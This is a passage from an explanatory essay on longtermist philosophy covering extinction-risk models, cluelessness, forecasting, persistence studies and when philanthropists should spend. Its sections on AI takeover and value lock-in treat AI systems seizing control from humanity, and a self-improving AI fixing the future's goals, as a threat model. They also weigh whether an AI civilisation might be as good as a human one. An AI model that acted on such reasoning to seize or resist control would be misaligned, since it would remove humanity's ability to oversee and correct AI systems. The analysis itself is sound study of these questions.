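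The model can also help in choosing between long-term projects. When most of the value comes from space settlement, cutting r by a factor of 10 can multiply the expected value by 10,000. Tarsney suggests that reforms of institutions and values are relatively easy to undo, or to achieve later if they fail now, so r is probably higher for them than for preventing extinction. MacAskill's argument that lock-in could happen this century challenges that suggestion. If some institutions could soon become as durable as extinction, reforming them would no longer have this disadvantage.

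### Preventing extinction when the risk stays constant

Although extinction may be permanent, preventing it once does not secure humanity's survival forever, because humanity can still die out later. The philosopher David Thorstad examines the consequences in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model by Toby Ord in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, R.

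A civilisation that gets through the present century can expect to last 1/R centuries in total, counting the present one, so getting through is worth v/R. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through by f × R. The gain is therefore:

fR × v/R = fv

Cutting this century's risk by a given proportion gains the same amount whether the risk per century is high or low. At a risk of 20% per century, getting through this one is worth five centuries. Cutting this century's risk by 1% of itself, to 19.8%, raises the chance of getting through by 0.2 percentage points, which gains 0.01 centuries, or the value of one extra year. At a risk of 2%, getting through is worth ten times as much, but the same proportional cut raises the chance by only a tenth as much, so the gain is again one year. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only one century's worth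 of value, because the danger would return in the next.

Comparing cuts of the same absolute size, which might seem fairer, makes the problem worse for anyone who thinks the risk is high. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only half a year when it is 20%.

Thorstad also modelled later centuries as more valuable. If a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about 50,000 of today's centuries when the risk per century is a constant 0.2%. When the risk is a constant 20%, the same cut is worth 4.5, because civilisation is unlikely to reach the centuries that hold most of the value.

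The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. A civilisation that survives this century can expect to last about 1,000 centuries in total. Cutting this century's risk by 1%, from 20% to 19.8%, still adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival, but the expected gain is now 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 centuries' worth of value, 200 times as much as under constant risk.

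The length of the dangerous period matters as much as how far the risk eventually falls. By Thorstad's figures, if the later risk is 0.1%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries when the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 when it lasts ten, and 0.1 when it lasts fifty. He compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it on every day of a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die within the year regardless and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

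Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough and soon enough to make preventing extinction astronomically valuable. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, includes the objection that such doubts don't justify near-certainty. It cites Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Someone who gives a 90% chance to constant 20% risk, and a 10% chance to a fall to 0.1% from next century, should value the 1% cut at 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 2, or about 0.21 centuries. That is 21 times its value under constant risk alone. Thorstad's result defeats the case for prevention only for people who are nearly sure that the risk will stay high. For everyone else, it shows that a high estimate of this century's risk is not enough to make prevention valuable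 without some reason to expect later centuries to be safer.

Tarsney's thresholds support the same conclusion. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year, some 16 times too high for his existential-risk spending to beat health spending even if humanity settles the stars. A risk of 0.1% per century is about 1 in 100,000 a year. At that rate, and on his pessimistic value of p, the existential-risk spending is worth 33,000 times as much as the health spending if humanity settles the stars, but far less than the health spending if humanity stays on Earth.

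### Who might replace humanity

If humans went extinct, another civilisation might eventually replace us. If most other mammals survived, as might happen in a pandemic, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50%. It would have hundreds of millions of years to do so before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If we treat both chances as 50%, there is a 25% chance that nobody would replace us. If the replacements would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is then worth about 75% less than if nobody replaced us.

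The size of the reduction depends on that last assumption. If the replacements would be half as good as humanity, the reduction is 37.5%. If they would be much better, preventing human extinction could be harmful in the long run. So the case for preventing extinction depends on a judgement about which civilisations are better, as well as on the belief that some civilisation is better than none.

AI systems that took control from humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. Someone who thinks that only extinction is worth trying to change, because it is hopeless to predict how good different civilisations would be, therefore has no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover. MacAskill suspects that most people will judge an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason why people willing to make that judgement should refuse to compare one human-led future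 with another.

A 75% reduction is small compared with the uncertainties in Tarsney's table, which span many powers of ten. It won't often change a comparison between long-term work and present-day charity, but it could reverse a close comparison between preventing extinction and improving the future if humanity survives.

The 75% figure also leaves out the time before replacements arrive. Tarsney assumes that they arrive at a rate of no more than one in a million per year, so the average wait would be at least a million years. The full 75% applies only if most of the future's value comes after they arrive.

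### What history can show

Persistence studies, in which economists link events from centuries ago to differences between people today, give some evidence on how long social changes last. In 2011 Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon combined estimates of how many people slave traders took from each African ethnic group with a 2005 survey covering 17 countries. Members of the groups that lost the most people reported less trust in their relatives, neighbours and local governments. Low trust might have encouraged the slave trade instead of resulting from it, so Nunn and Wantchekon also used each group's historical distance from the coast, which affected how exposed it was to the trade. In Asia, they found no similar link between distance from the coast and trust.

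Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nunn reported in 2013 that the descendants of people who farmed with ploughs have less equal attitudes to gender, and that fewer women among them work outside the home. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, which favoured men, whereas women did more of the work where people farmed with hoes. The pattern also appears among immigrants' children who grew up in the same country, so present-day laws and institutions can't be the whole explanation.

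The economist Morgan Kelly argues that much of the literature on persistence is less reliable than it looks. Places near each other tend to be alike in many ways, so a thousand survey locations may contain far less information than a thousand independent observations. Two variables that each change gradually across a map can also match by chance. Researchers usually measure confidence with the t statistic, an estimated effect divided by its standard error, and conventionally accept anything above about 2. Kelly's *Understanding persistence* (2020) covers 25 persistence studies from leading journals, of which 14 report a t statistic above 3.3 and six report one above 5.1. But with a realistic degree of similarity between neighbouring places, two sets of random noise can produce a t statistic beyond 3.8 about a fifth of the time.

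When Kelly applied three basic checks for such patterns, the estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Designs meant to isolate cause and effect tended to do no better than simple correlations. In another test, Kelly (2021) replaced the historical variable in 20 studies with artificial noise that had the same spatial structure. Few of the original variables performed substantially better than the noise.

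These tests don't prove that the past has no lasting influence. A real historical cause that spread gradually inland from a coast would also look like a smooth trend across a map, so a strict test could reject a true effect. The problem also depends on a study's design. Kelly found that correcting the standard errors usually made them larger in studies that compare places at one time, but smaller in those that follow the same places over time. Comparing immigrants' children only partly answers Kelly's criticism, because the countries their parents came from are still neighbours on a map.

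Even if the original results are right, they are weak evidence of the persistence that longtermists need. An effect with an even chance of surviving 200 years has about a 0.35% chance of ending each year, and lasts about 290 years on average. That is far short of the 7,400 years that Tarsney's more favourable scenario requires. Economists also tend to study events that seem to have had lasting effects, so their results are poor evidence of how long a typical effect lasts.

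Path-dependence is even harder to test, as the dispute over the abolition of slavery shows. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown to argue that abolition could easily not have happened. Slavery had existed in many societies for thousands of years. The British campaign grew from a small group, many of them Quakers, and gained support in the unusual political conditions after the American Revolution. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 while it was still profitable, and in the 1830s it agreed to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation. Industrial economies can also use forced labour, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union later did on an enormous scale.

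Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition succeeded in Britain because its sugar colonies were in decline and its industrial capitalists no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher later disputed the decline. But even if Williams was wrong about the economics, people outside Britain were also acting against slavery. Vermont's constitution of 1777 restricted it, the enslaved people of Haiti freed themselves by revolt, and France abolished it in its colonies in 1794. So many attempts in one generation suggest that someone would have succeeded without the British campaign. Napoleon's restoration of slavery in 1802, however, shows that abolition could be reversed.

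How much the campaign to abolish slavery mattered for the far future depends on how long slavery would have lasted if the campaign had failed. If later movements had each year had a 1% chance of succeeding, the campaign brought abolition forward by about a century on average. That would have benefited millions of people immensely but changed the far future little. If the alternative was a slave-owning industrial world that could have lasted for many thousands of years, the campaigners had more leverage over the long-run future than almost anyone before them. Historians can argue about which is more likely, but they can't observe what would have happened.

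## Testing whether an effect can be foreseen

A funder who knew that a campaign would change society for a million years, but had no idea whether for better or worse, would have no long-term reason to support it. Persistence only multiplies an effect's value, so to choose between projects, the funder also has to judge whether each effect would be good or bad. Premise 3 of the argument is that people can sometimes do this.

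Let p be the probability that an action makes the future better by an amount N, and suppose that otherwise it makes the future worse by the same amount. Its expected value is:

pN − (1 − p)N = (2p − 1)N

Suppose an action has probability p of saving N lives and otherwise loses N lives, so its expected value is (2p − 1)N. At p = 50%, this is zero however large N is. At 51%, it is +0.02N, or 20 billion lives if N is a trillion. But people seldom have evidence that separates 51% from 49%. If a funder can say only that p lies between 45% and 60%, the expected value lies anywhere between −0.10N and +0.20N, and the funder can't tell whether it is positive or negative. A larger N doesn't help, because it stretches the range in both directions. If the action also had a certain near-term benefit, the total would be positive across the whole range only if that benefit were larger than 0.10N. Otherwise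 the funder needs evidence that moves the whole range of p to one side of 50%.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Consequentialism and cluelessness* (2000), Lenman objects to judging actions by their results because people know almost nothing about most of the consequences of what they do. Consequences therefore seem to give them little reason to prefer one action to another. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Mogensen illustrates the problem with a German priest's story about his predecessor, Johann Kühberger. In the story, Kühberger as a boy saved another boy from drowning in the Danube, and he said that the boy he saved was Adolf Hitler.

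Effects that cancel out in expectation can still be enormous. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them, and then everyone whose path they cross. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to change which child they have. Everything that child does then follows from the good deed, and the number of altered lives grows with each generation. The good and bad effects are very unlikely to balance. If an action had a million independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total would on average be about 800 away from zero.

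But nobody can say whether these effects will be good or bad. Helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but ignoring her could just as plausibly lead to the same dictator. The two possibilities deserve equal probability, so p is exactly 50% for each such effect and its expected value is zero. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless, because we can still decide based on the foreseeable benefit to the old lady.

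This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and careless uses of it do lead to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of a half, by dividing the possibilities into red and not-red, or a tenth, by listing ten colours. Greaves replies that such cases defeat only an unrestricted version of the principle. Hardly anyone would give it up for a coin they know nothing about, and the statistics of medical trials often start from a similar assumption. Her reply is persuasive in the case of the old lady, where each story has an exact counterpart, although *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and harder cases fails.

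Complex cluelessness arises when people have some reasons to think one action's long-run effects would tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's main example is giving out bednets. Saving children may enlarge the population, because the survivors have children of their own, or shrink it, because parents who expect their children to live choose to have fewer. A larger population might strain the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign money for health care might also weaken the demands citizens make on their own governments. The arguments that the world has too many people and that it has too few are not symmetrical, so nothing here justifies setting p at 50%.

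Greaves is unsure how much this should trouble anyone. Decisions about which degree to take, whether to have children or whether to go to war have the same structure, and most people make them without feeling paralysed. She suggests that either would-be donors worry too much about their uncertainty or the three conditions don't capture what bothers them.

### Comparing ordinary charities

Mogensen argues that complex cluelessness may leave a donor unable to rank even ordinary charities. He represents the donor's beliefs as imprecise credences, a set of probability functions that each give a complete assignment of probabilities the evidence allows. He then applies the maximality rule, which says that a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in the set.

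Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. Against Malaria Foundation gives out bednets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that this saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500. A life matters more than a wish, but both are small beside the possible long-run effects. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. By that estimate, a gift that saved one child but raised the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 10 quadrillion would do more harm than good. No study could detect so small a change or show whether the risk rose or fell. If even one function in the set favours Make-A-Wish, the donor doesn't prefer bednets overall. The donor also doesn't prefer the wishes or consider the two gifts equally good, and may give to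 either charity.

The rule compares options under one function at a time, so overlapping ranges alone don't produce this result. Suppose two malaria charities have the same uncertain long-run effect, worth anywhere from −0.10N to +0.20N, but one of them also saves five more lives. That charity is better by five lives under every function, so the donor should prefer it. Mogensen's conclusion casts doubt on comparisons between projects whose long-run effects differ in unknown ways. That includes most comparisons between causes, but fewer of those within a single cause.

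Mogensen concedes that no accepted theory specifies how widely a person's probabilities should spread, so his claim that at least one probability function favours Make-A-Wish rests on intuition. He defends the maximality rule only as too plausible to dismiss. A stricter rule permits an option only if it is the best one available under some probability function. If bednets did harm by increasing the population, family planning would presumably be better than both bednets and Make-A-Wish, so the stricter rule might exclude Make-A-Wish. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but says he cannot find a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain people are.

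Work aimed directly at the far future might escape the difficulty. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball blown around a putting green by the wind. Its path is unpredictable while it rolls, but if it drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is permanent in the same way. A person who can foresee nothing else about the next thousand years may still judge survival to be better than extinction, and so have a clear view of which outcome to work towards.

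Knowing which outcome to aim for does not tell anyone how to bring it about. Mogensen points out that people have no good evidence that projects to reduce extinction risk succeed, and cannot get any soon. Public warnings about engineered viruses, for example, might prompt governments to take precautions or might give an attacker ideas. Thorstad also suspects that few options have long-run effects that people can foresee.

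### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Assigning even a range of probabilities requires a list of things that might happen. Someone in 1800 who weighed the benefits of steam power against its smoke could not have put a probability on global warming, because nobody had yet described the greenhouse effect. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that because of this kind of unawareness, people who aim at the good of everyone, everywhere and at all times, have no grounds for preferring any action to any other.

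The essay belongs to a sequence, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, and the argument has three steps:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person has to expect its total consequences to be better. Since nobody can list them all, this means something like expecting that a far more powerful reasoner with the same evidence would rank it higher.
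2. If the person's understanding is too coarse, equally reasonable ways of filling in the missing detail give opposite answers, and choosing between them would be arbitrary.
3. When the consequences extend across the cosmos, people's understanding of every real choice is that coarse.

DiGiovanni argues that unknown good and bad possibilities don't cancel out as the dictators do in the old lady example, because people's ignorance is not so evenly balanced. Each newly discovered possibility is evidence about what else people may have missed, and that evidence can point in several directions at once. For example, Bostrom argued that the prospect of settling the stars, which had seemed a reason for haste, was a reason for caution, and nobody knows how many more such reversals are to come.

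Even if the argument is right, honesty, compassion and special duties can still guide a person who has no idea which action is best for the universe. But a single justified comparison between two available actions would refute the argument. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, suggests looking for one by starting with an idealised case, such as a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe. The next step is to add real-world complications gradually and see where the justified preference for not pressing the button disappears. Buhler doesn't claim to have found a real choice where such a preference survives, but thinks step 3 may be vulnerable to this test.

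In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the entries did not significantly change the judges' minds, and that the judges withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. Because DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, the result is weak evidence that the argument is sound, but it suggests that the argument's leading defenders have not yet seen a reply that convinces them.

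### Acting on an uncertain judgement

One response is to insist on a single best guess. A person who, after careful thought, leans very slightly towards "better" sets p at 51% and acts on the resulting +0.02N. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the discomfort as a sign that the guess is fragile, meaning that a little more evidence or thought could shift it a long way. A fragile guess is still a probability, so the person can still act on it. However, two careful people with the same evidence may settle on 51% and 49%. One then supports a project as worth 20 billion lives, while the other opposes it as a loss of 20 billion, and neither can give a reason for the difference.

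Refusing to name a single probability can also mean missing a certain gain, as a problem from the philosopher Adam Elga shows. Suppose someone can place the chance of rain only between 10% and 80%. The first bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. The second pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Each bet has a positive expected value at one end of the range and a negative one at the other, so the maximality rule allows the person to decline the first and then decline the second, even though taking both would have gained $5 whatever the weather.

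The same example suggests looking for robust options, which come out ahead under every probability in the range. The two bets are robust only when taken together. A funder might likewise support two projects whose possible harms offset each other, but knowing that they do requires some of the knowledge the funder lacks. Insisting on robustness can also rule out every ambitious project, because almost anything that could greatly improve the far future could conceivably damage it. If DiGiovanni is right about unawareness, an option that looks robust has been checked only against the possibilities people have thought of.

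Greaves and colleagues suggest funding research first. Research that narrowed the range for p from 45–60% to 52–60% would settle the direction of the effect, but narrowing it to 48–55% would not. The value of doing research first therefore depends on how likely it is to settle the direction and how much is lost by waiting. Research also has unforeseen effects of its own. For example, a study of how civilisations collapse could help people who want to cause a collapse.

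A person can also set aside the effects that nobody can assess and decide on the rest, which some philosophers call bracketing. One of the essays that shared second place in the competition defends a version of it. Bracketing restores the ordinary ranking of charities, since a donor who leaves out effects on population and extinction can go back to comparing saving a child's life with granting a child's wish. It is a serious problem for longtermists, because the effects they would have to leave out may be the ones that gave their work its leverage. The result can also depend on how a person groups the effects. Someone might be confident that economic growth brings useful inventions and that it brings pollution, but unable to say which matters more. Both effects count if they are assessed separately, but both are left out if they are assessed together as "the effects of growth".

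*A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) explores the most relaxed response, which is to carry on as before. If the argument is correct, people have no reason to choose one action over another, so they lose nothing by assuming that it is wrong. This works for someone who cares only about the impartial good. Anyone who also cares about keeping promises or helping their neighbours could lose something, because those reasons might have decided the matter if the impartial ones gave no guidance. A funder who acts on this basis should at least admit to betting that the argument is mistaken, which is different from having evidence that the project will do good.

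### The record of long-range forecasts

Forecasts deserve more trust if past forecasts have been accurate. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts on politics and economics. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that simple statistical rules did better than most of the experts. Accuracy fell for forecasts further ahead, though it remained significantly above chance.

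Most of those forecasts covered only a few years. Tetlock and colleagues later published longer-range results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters had estimated how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, or to have their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders, even over the shorter periods. Accuracy on borders also declined faster as the period lengthened. So some foresight over 25 years is possible, but it depends heavily on the subject.

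The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a wider set of questions over a shorter time. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, to make predictions for dates from the next few years up to 2100. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute scored the questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what occurred, and experts 24.6%. The more accurate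 forecasters did not hold systematically different views on long-run risk, so near-term accuracy did not help show which forecasts for the century would prove right.

These studies don't directly measure foresight over a century or more, and simple extrapolation is discouraging. Suppose someone now answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their 20-point advantage over guessing halves for every 25 years further ahead they predict. They would be right 51.25% of the time about events a century away. At a thousand years, their advantage would be less than one in a trillion.

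A longtermist doesn't always need forecasts like that. If a project works by preventing a catastrophe in the next 20 years, the forecaster has to be right only about those 20 years, and the case for its later effects rests on the argument that extinction is permanent. Slow reforms of culture or education depend on a long chain of later events, so the poor record of such forecasts is a stronger reason to doubt them. Even for a near-term project, though, a funder needs to know how much a particular action would change the chance of an event. Forecasting tournaments seldom test this, because they usually ask only whether the event will happen.

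### Judging an AI civilisation

Preventing an AI takeover may not improve the far future even if the project succeeds completely, so its long-run effect is hard to foresee. The AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own, so the case for preventing a takeover depends on judging that civilisation worse than one people control, rather than just preferring some civilisation to none.

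Let H be the expected value of the future under human control and A its expected value under AI systems that have taken over, on a scale where an empty universe is worth zero. Reducing the chance of a takeover by d is then worth:

d × (H − A)

If A is zero, this is as valuable as preventing an extinction after which nobody replaces humanity. If A is half of H, it is worth half as much. If we know only that A is between zero and 1.2 times H, the value could be anywhere from +dH to −0.2dH, so we can't tell whether it is positive or negative.

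There are reasons to fear that AI systems willing to seize power would produce something worthless. Systems that act against humanity's wishes have shown that they don't share its aims, or at least don't respect its choices. They might pursue goals that benefit no one, and they might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation could contain nobody whose life goes well. But they might also be conscious and content, and they would have learned much of what they know from human writing. Humans, meanwhile, have practised slavery for thousands of years and may do comparable things again. The arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not justify treating an AI civilisation and a human one as equally valuable. Weighing these arguments is a case of complex cluelessness, or close to it.

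How good the future would be under humans matters just as much. MacAskill used an illustration in which humanity survives but the future is only 10% as good as it could feasibly be. On that figure, an AI civilisation with a one in ten chance of being nearly ideal, and otherwise worth nothing, would be as good in expectation as a human one. Someone who opposes AI takeover on long-term grounds has to believe either that a very good AI civilisation is less likely than that or that humans will do better than the illustration supposes.

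Someone might accept this judgement but refuse to compare human-controlled futures with each other, arguing that any two of them are much more alike than either is to an AI-controlled one. In Forethought's essay on persistence, MacAskill replies that human-controlled futures probably vary dramatically in value and are equally easy to imagine today. Anyone who thinks comparing them is hopeless should be less sure that an AI civilisation would be worse.

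A funder also has to judge whether a project would reduce the chance of takeover, since some safety research might speed up the development of dangerous systems. Suppose the funder is 80% confident that the project would reduce the chance and, independently, 80% confident that takeover would be worse than human control. The project improves the future if both judgements are right or both are wrong, so it has a 68% chance (0.64 + 0.04) of doing so. With equal stakes on either side, its expected value is 0.36N. If the funder could only narrow its confidence in the second judgement to between 45% and 80%, the expected value would range from −0.06N to +0.36N.

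People who can't make the comparison have another reason to oppose AI takeover. While humans remain in control, they can study AI minds and hand over power later if that turns out to be better, but a takeover would probably be impossible to undo. This is a strong reason to delay if the people in control would study the question and act on the answer. A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power might not do either.

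## Deciding whether to act now or save for later

A person who has found a project with lasting and foreseeable effects can pay for it this year or save the money for a better one. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Civilisation might last for billions of years, so waiting two centuries would sacrifice only a tiny part of the future. MacAskill infers that longtermists should save unless they find a strong reason to spend. The obvious reason would be that the present is unusually influential, so a given sum does far more good if spent directly now than later.

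The 17,000-fold figure overstates a fund's gain in influence when the funder competes with other people. If investment returns exceed the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, the fund's share of the economy grows only about 7-fold in 200 years. By then, researchers' salaries will have risen with the economy, and a donor trying to sway a government will face richer opponents.

In this debate, investing includes more than buying shares and bonds. MacAskill also counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists. Research can be an investment too, because it costs money now and its benefit comes later, when someone makes a better decision.

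### Trammell's model of when to spend

The economist Philip Trammell studies how much a philanthropist should spend on present projects and how much to invest for future ones, the question of Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*. As MacAskill describes the basic model, the good a funder does at a given time depends on how much it spends, how quickly returns diminish, and a scale factor for the opportunities of that time. The scale factor is influentialness. In symbols:

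good done at time t = h(t) × u(x(t))

Here x(t) is spending at time t, h(t) is how influential that time is, and u is a function that flattens as spending rises. Trammell uses u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of x when γ = 1. A higher γ means returns diminish faster.

The best time to spend depends heavily on γ, the rate at which returns diminish. Suppose a funder has $10 million and can spend it now, in 200 years, or partly at each date. If returns don't diminish at all, the funder should save everything unless the present is more than 17,000 times as influential. If returns are logarithmic and the two dates are equally influential, the funder should spend $5 million now and invest the rest. The interest rate doesn't affect this split, because growing the investment 17,000-fold adds the same amount to the logarithm of later spending however much the funder saved. If returns are logarithmic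 but the present is ten times as influential as the later date, the funder should spend about $9.1 million now.

In the discussion below *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, Carl Shulman pointed out that with logarithmic returns, a period that is ten times as influential should get ten times the spending. A funder therefore needs only a rough idea of how the present compares with other times, and doesn't have to settle whether it is the most influential time ever.

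Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the best rate of spending for a sole funder when influentialness stays constant. The funder should spend a fixed share α of what remains each year:

α = (rγ − r + δ)/γ

The return on investment is r, and δ is the yearly rate at which the funder discounts later benefits. An impartial funder doesn't discount for time alone, but MacAskill notes that δ still has to cover the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in, after which the money would be useless. If returns to spending are logarithmic, the share of the fund to spend each year, α, equals δ. When the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in is 0.5%, the funder spends 0.5% of the fund each year and the rest grows. When it is 10%, the funder spends 10%, and a fund earning 5% shrinks.

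With slowly diminishing returns (γ = 0.5), a 5% return and a δ of 0.5%, the formula gives a negative number. In that case no plan is best, because the funder could improve any plan by waiting longer, but a funder who always waited would never do any good. MacAskill argues that waiting eventually stops being worthwhile, because knowledge will improve more slowly and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence.

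Whether to save also depends on what other funders do. When two funders with different discount rates support the same cause, Trammell finds an equilibrium in which only the impatient one spends at first and only the patient one spends later. The impatient funder can even spend faster than it otherwise would, because it knows the patient one will pay later. A patient donor in a field with many impatient funders therefore has a reason to save, even if the present is fairly influential. In a field that hardly anyone funds, the same donor can't leave the early work to others.

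### The value of knowing more

Future people may also spend better because they know more. MacAskill imagines a funder who has a 60% chance of choosing the right use for a unit of resources, and a later person who has an 80% chance because they have better evidence. The right use is worth 1 and any other use is worth 0. The expected value is therefore 0.6 if the funder spends the resources and 0.8 if the later person does, so the funder should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 in value to pass them on. If value is proportional to resources, the later person could lose a quarter of them and still do as well as the funder, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

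The same reasoning applies when the opportunities might change. Suppose the best option today is worth 1. If someone later has an even chance of finding an option worth 2, and otherwise has one worth 0.5, waiting has an expected value of 1.25. If the chance of finding the better option is only 10%, the expected value of waiting falls to 0.65, and the funder should spend now.

### The time of perils and value lock-in

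Either of the two views behind Parfit's claim would favour acting now. One is that extinction risk is unusually high, which MacAskill calls the time of perils view, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, nuclear weapons began the dangerous period and engineered pathogens are making it worse, but within a few centuries people will either become wise enough to control such technologies or spread to other planets. The view supports spending now only if the risk will fall (constant high risk would leave little future to protect) and if people can do an unusual amount to reduce it today.

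MacAskill associates the other view, value lock-in, with Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their account, an AI system improves its own intelligence, which makes it better at improving itself, until it surpasses all of humanity combined, perhaps within days or weeks. Its goals, or those of whoever controls it, then determine what happens to everything within reach.

A fund that starts spending after either period has ended is too late. Both views still leave room for saving within the period. If the decisive moment were a hundred years away, a donor today should probably let the money grow for most of that time. Spending now is justified only if the present is more influential than both the coming decades and the distant future.

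### The base-rate argument

MacAskill argues against the hinge of history claim, which says that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will live. He argues that before looking at any evidence, each of us should expect to be as influential as a person picked at random from that number. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. If humanity settles 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, the chance falls to about one in a million trillion.

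Evidence can raise a low starting probability, or prior. The strength of the evidence is its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. Going from one in 100 million to about one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance (p = 0.05) has a Bayes factor of about 3, as Harris also explains in *Summary*. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology can be three million times as strong as such a trial.

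That comparison makes the gap look wider than it is, because the strengths of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen such trials with positive results would together multiply the odds by more than 10 million. MacAskill also accepts that evidence often overcomes tiny priors. Anyone who sees a shuffled pack of cards laid out in a jumbled order should believe the cards are in that order, although its prior probability was about 1 in 10⁶⁸.

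MacAskill's stronger argument is that believing we live at the hinge of history suggests biased reasoning, much as a pack of cards in perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled it. People notice the events of their own time more than those of other centuries, and those who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high. People have also made this mistake before. The statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the other Chinese states by telling him, "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages". If one century in a hundred would have seemed pivotal to its inhabitants, as MacAskill supposed in 2019, then the fact that ours seems pivotal multiplies the odds that it is by at most 100.

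### The evidence MacAskill grants

MacAskill thinks the present is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach everyone, messages travel almost instantly, and any donor controls a larger share of all resources than they would in a civilisation spread over many stars. He says this should cause a "major update" towards the hinge claim.

He considers rapid economic growth even better evidence. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even if it grew by only 2% a year, in 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth has to slow down. Cold Takes' *Most important century* uses the same limit to argue that the present is extraordinary. When growth is fast, people work through possible inventions quickly and are more likely to reach a decisive one.

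MacAskill adds that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Spreading that 10% evenly over the 100 centuries gives the present century a 0.1% chance of being the most influential. In 2019, he tentatively put that chance at between 0.1% and 1%. He had therefore already moved very far from his prior, using evidence no more formal than the arguments he distrusted.

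But he sees limits to both arguments. Humanity may stay on Earth for thousands of years, and other planets would offer little protection against a hostile AI. The argument from fast growth applies equally to many of the coming centuries, and fast growth makes long-term plans harder to carry out.

### Disputes over the prior

Mogensen objects that MacAskill's version of the claim differs from Parfit's. MacAskill's assumes that the future population will be vast, so if we knew it was true, we would know that humanity survives and would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction. Parfit meant a time when survival is in doubt. Mogensen suggests assuming only that the expected number of future people is vast.

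If N is the number of people in millions, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive now are the last. N is 7,700 in that case, which alone adds 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior chance. That is about 13 trillion times as large as one in a million trillion.

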